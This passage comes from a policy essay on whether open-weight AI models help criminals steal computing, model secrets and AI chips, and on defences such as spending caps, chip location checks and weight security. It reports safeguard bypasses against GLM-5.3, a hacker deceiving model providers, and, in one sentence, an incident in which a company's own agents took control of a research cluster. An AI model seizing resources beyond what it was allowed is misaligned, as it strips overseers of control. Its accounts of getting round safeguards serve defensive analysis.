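Even with an agent's help, someone committing cloud fraud would therefore have to steal about a hundred times as much as in the largest prosecuted case to match even the cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. Many small thefts could supply a criminal business, but providers would have to miss an enormous number of them before the thieves had enough computing power to train a frontier model.

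Stolen secrets may be worth more than stolen computing. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, or $4.5 billion, went to experiments, artificial training data and other work besides the final training runs. A competitor who knew what had worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, as Denain and Wu point out. If a stolen document saved a rival only 2% of that $4.5 billion, it would be worth $90 million, nearly 17 times the value of the computing Ho took.

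Rivals also learn from publications, rumours and a model's visible behaviour, so theft would save them only the work of discovering what these sources don't reveal. If companies that follow the leaders learn this way, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale, fits this pattern, but Z.AI's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

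### The misuser's other options

Someone who wants an agent to help with a crime can also use a closed model and lie to its provider. The Ethiopian hacker misrepresented the purpose of his work in more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but he carried on. Uren says this happened because legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look alike unless the provider knows who is asking and why. An open model that refused nothing would have given this man very little extra help.

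Newer closed models may be harder to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never defeated those of Anthropic's protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and a determined criminal would try more than simple techniques. The figures for GLM-5.3 also matter less than they seem to, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

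Stolen access is the cheapest way to use a strong model. One resale service charged about $60 a month for access to a closed model. Renting hardware to run Kimi K3 for one year costs as much as nearly 600 years of access at that price. But stolen access can end whenever the victim notices the bill or the provider notices the use, so it suits short jobs better than a long attack on one company. Criminals might also use both kinds of model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

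Only hired people can do some of the work, such as receiving a delivery, meeting a supplier or persuading a former colleague to vouch for them. But they can also inform on whoever hired them. Willy Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case, must now give evidence if prosecutors ask. Using a model avoids that risk, but the model's records can be just as damaging. OALABS learned the Ethiopian hacker's full name from files, including his CV, that he had left on a machine he was using for attacks. Running an open model prevents a provider from monitoring its use, but doesn't remove evidence from the user's own computers.

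Nobody can ban a user from an open model or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues add that users can strip out any labels meant to identify the model's output, so a forged document need not show that a machine wrote it. But the user has to accept a model some months behind the best and may have to find the hardware to run it. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that open models kept pace on important benchmarks but could not match closed ones as dependable agents across varied situations. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done well on simulated networks, though these are benchmarks too. Someone who can easily replace a banned account has little reason to accept a weaker model, but someone planning months of work against a valuable target has much more.

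### Is the added risk small?

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add to that from closed ones, and researchers who follow the question closely disagree about it. AISI says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The short lag between closed and open models makes this more urgent because it gives defenders less time to prepare.

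That head start is useful only if defenders can fix the flaws they find, and so far repairs have been slow. According to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software by May 22, 2026. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, about 14%, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. The median time to resolve a flaw on the American government's list of flaws known to be under attack had risen from 32 days to 43. Aspen Digital uses these figures to argue that governments should help defenders instead of restricting models. The figures also support AISI's concern, because a few months' warning is less useful when repairs take so long.

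Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the danger has been exaggerated. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected existing trends to accelerate and produce more incidents, but he did not expect a sudden leap. He also noted that events could disprove predictions of severe harm from current open models.

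A series of serious flaws in widely used software then came to light, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but admits to being nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The October disclosures don't settle the argument, because a count of reported flaws doesn't show which models found them or whether a thief used them before they were reported.

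Lambert's observation about GLM-5.3 is better evidence against sudden, visible disasters than against theft. Power cuts and bank failures would make the news at once, but Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads, even though it had the logs. If someone used GLM-5.3 to copy an AI company's training methods in September 2026, the company might well not know by December.

A related argument is that open models mostly help people who are already good at hacking. Uren says they speed up experts' work but can't yet run a whole campaign on their own, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But the man in Uren's example was not an expert, and ready-made copies without safeguards let users skip the hardest step.

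*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate which attackers gain from AI. Each model has four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In these models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack. They did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

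In their approach, expected harm is roughly the product of the four factors, so modest gains compound. If a model raised each factor by 25%, expected harm would rise to 2.4 times its former level (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.44). But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine risk models, and language models simulating experts provided the estimates for the other eight. The study also compares attackers who use AI with attackers who use almost none, so it doesn't show how much an open model adds to what a closed one already offered.

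Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face turned to an open model, GLM-5.2, after the July break-in because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests to analyse the attack. Aspen Digital argues that defenders have other advantages, including lawful access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people. Zhang's reply to such arguments is that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard every route. Each argument holds for some targets. A company like Hugging Face has staff who can put an open model to work within hours, but a small firm with a stolen cloud password probably has nobody who could do this.

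Companies that sell closed models have a commercial interest in restricting open ones, so Anthropic's warnings about GLM-5.3 deserve some suspicion. Lawfare cites an anonymous source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who says that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months. But the case for concern doesn't depend on Anthropic's warnings, because government evaluators with no model to sell have also found that open models are only months behind.

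Part of the disagreement is about how much harm would count. Lambert is answering people who feared an "actual disaster", which is how the podcast host Rob Wiblin described Mythos Preview falling into the wrong hands. Theft of computing power or secrets does much less harm than that. One company might face a million-dollar bill, and another might lose its technical lead. Even if Lambert is right that society would cope with an open model as strong as Mythos Preview, criminals could still use it to steal considerably more than they do now.

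## Which defences work when the model cannot be monitored?

Refusals, monitoring and bans don't restrain someone who runs an uncensored model on private hardware, so whoever holds the computing power or the secret must protect it. Writing about misuse in general in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) similarly considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because they can turn to open ones. He advises policymakers to concentrate on the effects of misuse.

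Defences that rely on the attacker's model refusing are useless here, and those that rely on a document looking genuine get weaker as forgeries become easier to make. Stronger defences rely on things that AI does little to make easier to fake, such as a machine's physical location or a record of paid bills.

### Limits and alarms in the cloud

A cloud provider can limit how much a new customer may owe. Suppose the limit starts at $1,000 and doubles each time the customer uses it up and pays. A fraudster would have to pay ten bills, rising from $1,000 to $512,000 and totalling about $1 million, before they could default on another $1 million. If they mined 30 cents of cryptocurrency per dollar of computing, slightly more than Charles Parks managed, they would lose about $400,000. Someone who wanted the computing for AI would get it at about half price, but would still have to pay about $1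 million.

A forged letter can't get around a rule like this, but the rule would also hold back an honest start-up that suddenly needed more machines. A payment record doesn't prove that a customer is honest. Ho Jun Jia was impersonating another man, whose finance staff allegedly paid some of Ho's bills. A fraudster could also open a thousand accounts and default on $1,000 in each. An AI agent could fill in the forms, but each account would need its own identity and means of payment, so the provider's best response is to look for what the accounts have in common.

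Accounts that share a payment card or an unusual pattern of work may well have the same owner. But each provider sees only its own customers, and Ho and Parks each used two providers, so providers would catch more by exchanging warnings. There appears to be no published figure for how much this would help. The nearest is Microsoft's own estimate that fraudulent sign-ups fell by 60% after it acted against Storm-1152, but that fall reflects the loss of a large supplier of fake accounts, not the exchange of warnings.

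These measures do little when a thief uses an honest customer's credentials, because the account has a good record. But the customer can cap its own spending. One of Sysdig's victims lost $10,000 an hour for three hours, and a hard limit of $1,000 a day would have stopped the loss after six minutes. The limit would also cut off the company's own service on an unusually busy day, so some companies will prefer a warning. With a warning, the loss depends on how quickly somebody responds. If a thief spends $100,000 a day, a response within an hour keeps the loss to about $4,200, but the loss exceeds $260,000 if the theft starts at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning.

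Alarms work best when they react to something the customer never does. Several victims of LLMjacking were billed for AI services they had never switched on. An alarm on first use would have given them almost no false alarms, and blocking the services until an employee asked for them would have been safer still.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. Many cloud keys work until somebody cancels them, and often nobody does. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid ones it had found in 2022 still worked. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to anyone who finds it later. Short expiry times would also hurt resellers, who sell access by the month and would have to keep finding new victims. They do much less against a fast intruder. In the November 2025 break-in that Sysdig studied, the intruder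 gained administrative control in eight minutes, well before a fresh one-hour credential would have expired.

### Checking where a chip is

Ping-based location verification checks where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer at a known place. A smuggler would find this reply time harder to fake than papers that place a server in Malaysia. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond there and back must come from within about 100 kilometres. A signal from Kuala Lumpur would need at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, and return. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The chip also has to sign its reply cryptographically, to show that the right chip is answering.

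*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged delay-based methods harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has since compared ping-based checks with other options. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. His team wanted a method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only ping-based checks and physical inspections qualify. It rejected inspections by video or mail, inventory software and satellite positioning, in each case partly for security reasons.

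The team also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but probably not on any single one, because it held across so many combinations of them. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicions.

The alleged Supermicro scheme shows how signed replies and inspections could work together. Replica servers might fool someone counting machines in a warehouse, but they could not have sent signed replies. Missing replies wouldn't prove smuggling, since chips in storage don't send them either, but they would give inspectors a reason to visit that warehouse and switch the machines on.

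Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) collects some limits of ping-based checks from other reports. CSET estimates that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, equivalent to a timing error of a third of a millisecond. This can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. Well-resourced adversaries might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

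A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also says that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, an objection that looks weaker now that Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has started doing something similar. The point about users still holds, so location checks can catch a smuggled server but not a disguised rental or a stolen cloud account.

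On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and governments use the records in audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China.

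The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took over 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The A100, H100 and H200 chips in the Tampa and Houston cases are older. A front company that orders servers for its own use, as the intermediary in the Supermicro case allegedly claimed to do, may not count as a neocloud.

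### The Chip Security Act and the people to enforce it

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether advanced chips sold abroad have gone somewhere forbidden. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act had not become law as of early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

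In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

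How much the Chip Security Act achieves depends on which method the department picks. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic certifications by an American company, and ping-based checks, and it allows others. Before accepting a certification, the department would have to find that the company kept secure control of its chips, but a certification is only a document, and a dishonest insider could still sign it.

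Audits can also fail if smugglers can predict and prepare for them, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version approved in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require random ones. The department would have up to a year after the Act passes to impose its requirement. That seems achievable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be in place in about a year.

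Someone then has to follow up the leads. The department's export agency, BIS, already works from trade and licence data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and visits to buyers abroad. Smuggling is nearly impossible to suppress, partly because of the agency's "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

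Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a department that now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, so it might receive fewer tips. For a few shipments, the government has a simpler method, which is to hide tracking devices in them. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities had done this with shipments they considered likely to be diverted. The devices work for chips of any age, but officials must already suspect the buyer.

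### Protecting weights and protecting methods

An AI company already knows where its secrets are, because it keeps them itself. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would take years of work and help from governments.

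Companies' public goals mostly fall in the middle of this scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some companies had committed to withstanding syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, recommends level 2 for a model that could seriously help hackers and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 is meant to stop a lone professional, and level 4 is meant to stop capable states' routine operations. De Gregorio notes that a draft of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers refers to level 3 and to programmes against insider threats.

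These are goals, and no leading developer appears to have published an outside audit of the level it has reached. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is discouraging because the company's own agents took control of a research cluster.

Limits on outbound data are among the more promising protections for weights. A machine that runs a model for customers mostly needs to send out text, which takes up very little space. If a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold a model as large as Kimi K3, copying its 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights would take 140 days. An intruder would face this limit however capable their AI agent was, and would have to avoid discovery for almost five months. The limit would inconvenience the company's engineers, who sometimes have good reasons to move weights between data centres and would need an exception each time.

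The same limit would hardly slow the theft of a training method, which may fit in a short document. RAND recommends keeping weights on a few closely watched systems and letting fewer people access them. A company can't isolate a method from the researchers who use it, but it can divide the knowledge among them. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted who could know about certain projects and blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without approval. But secrecy between teams slows research, because people repeat one another's mistakes.

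Companies can also log who opens which files, but the logs help only if someone reads them in time, and Google did not read Linwei Ding's soon enough. A model could read logs that no human team has time to read. These companies now let AI agents do much of their programming, so they have to limit what each agent and each employee can read.

### Holding back an open release

Before releasing an open model, its developer can test what a malicious user could make it do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that performs too well on those tests. De Gregorio considers it technically infeasible to require developers to prevent modification after release, because users run the models on their own machines.

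Delaying the release of a model's weights is a milder option than withholding them. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after offering the model online, which gave government evaluators time to test it. The developer can also watch for misuse during such a gap.

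Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test but not for many repairs. The median time to resolve a flaw that attackers are known to be using is 43 days. A longer delay would help more, but only until a competitor published an equally capable model. Legitimate users would also have to wait, including hospitals that can't send patients' records to an online service and security teams that need a model without a provider's filters, as Hugging Face did in July. Rescorla adds that users need both hosted and open models from developers they can trust, because a model from anyone else might be malicious. If only cautious developers delay, some of their users will switch to less cautious ones.

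Releasing weights to approved users first is riskier than offering the model online, because one dishonest recipient can leak them, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. De Gregorio suggests exploring a compromise in which most of a model is open but the parts most useful for hacking require a licence or an identity check. He concedes that this is technically challenging. It would also rely on documents to verify users, and on nobody who passed the check sharing the restricted part.

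### Proposals to "know your agent"

Online services increasingly deal with software agents acting for people, and researchers have proposed extending "know your customer" checks to these agents. In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) traces the phrase "know your agent" to a 2025 paper by Chaffer. Most proposals would give each agent a verifiable identity, link the agent to a person or company, and keep a record of what it was authorised to do.

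In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) applies the idea to payments. Under his scheme, a human or institution remains legally responsible, and the agent may act only within a set mandate. He points out that an agent can't simply become a customer in conventional finance, because someone has to open an account and pass the usual checks. In decentralised finance, where programs on a public ledger replace banks, software can already control a wallet and make transactions without these steps.

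Quadri has built software that scores agents for risk and keeps a tamper-evident log of their actions. It detected 89% of 1,200 hostile probes, but the probes imitated outsiders trying to corrupt a company's agent, and the design assumes that the agent's operator is trustworthy. A thief operating their own agent has no reason to install the software.

Registering agents would restrain thieves only if services gave unregistered agents less, for instance a free trial but no credit. Services would still have to recognise agents posing as human customers, and thieves could steal a registered agent's credentials as they now steal cloud keys. A registered identity is also only as reliable as the check on the person behind it, which may be only a photograph of a passport. A refundable deposit would be cruder but harder to fake. An agent can fill in a thousand registration forms for very little money,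 but deposits of $100 each would tie up $100,000, and the service could keep the money if the accounts turned out to be fraudulent.
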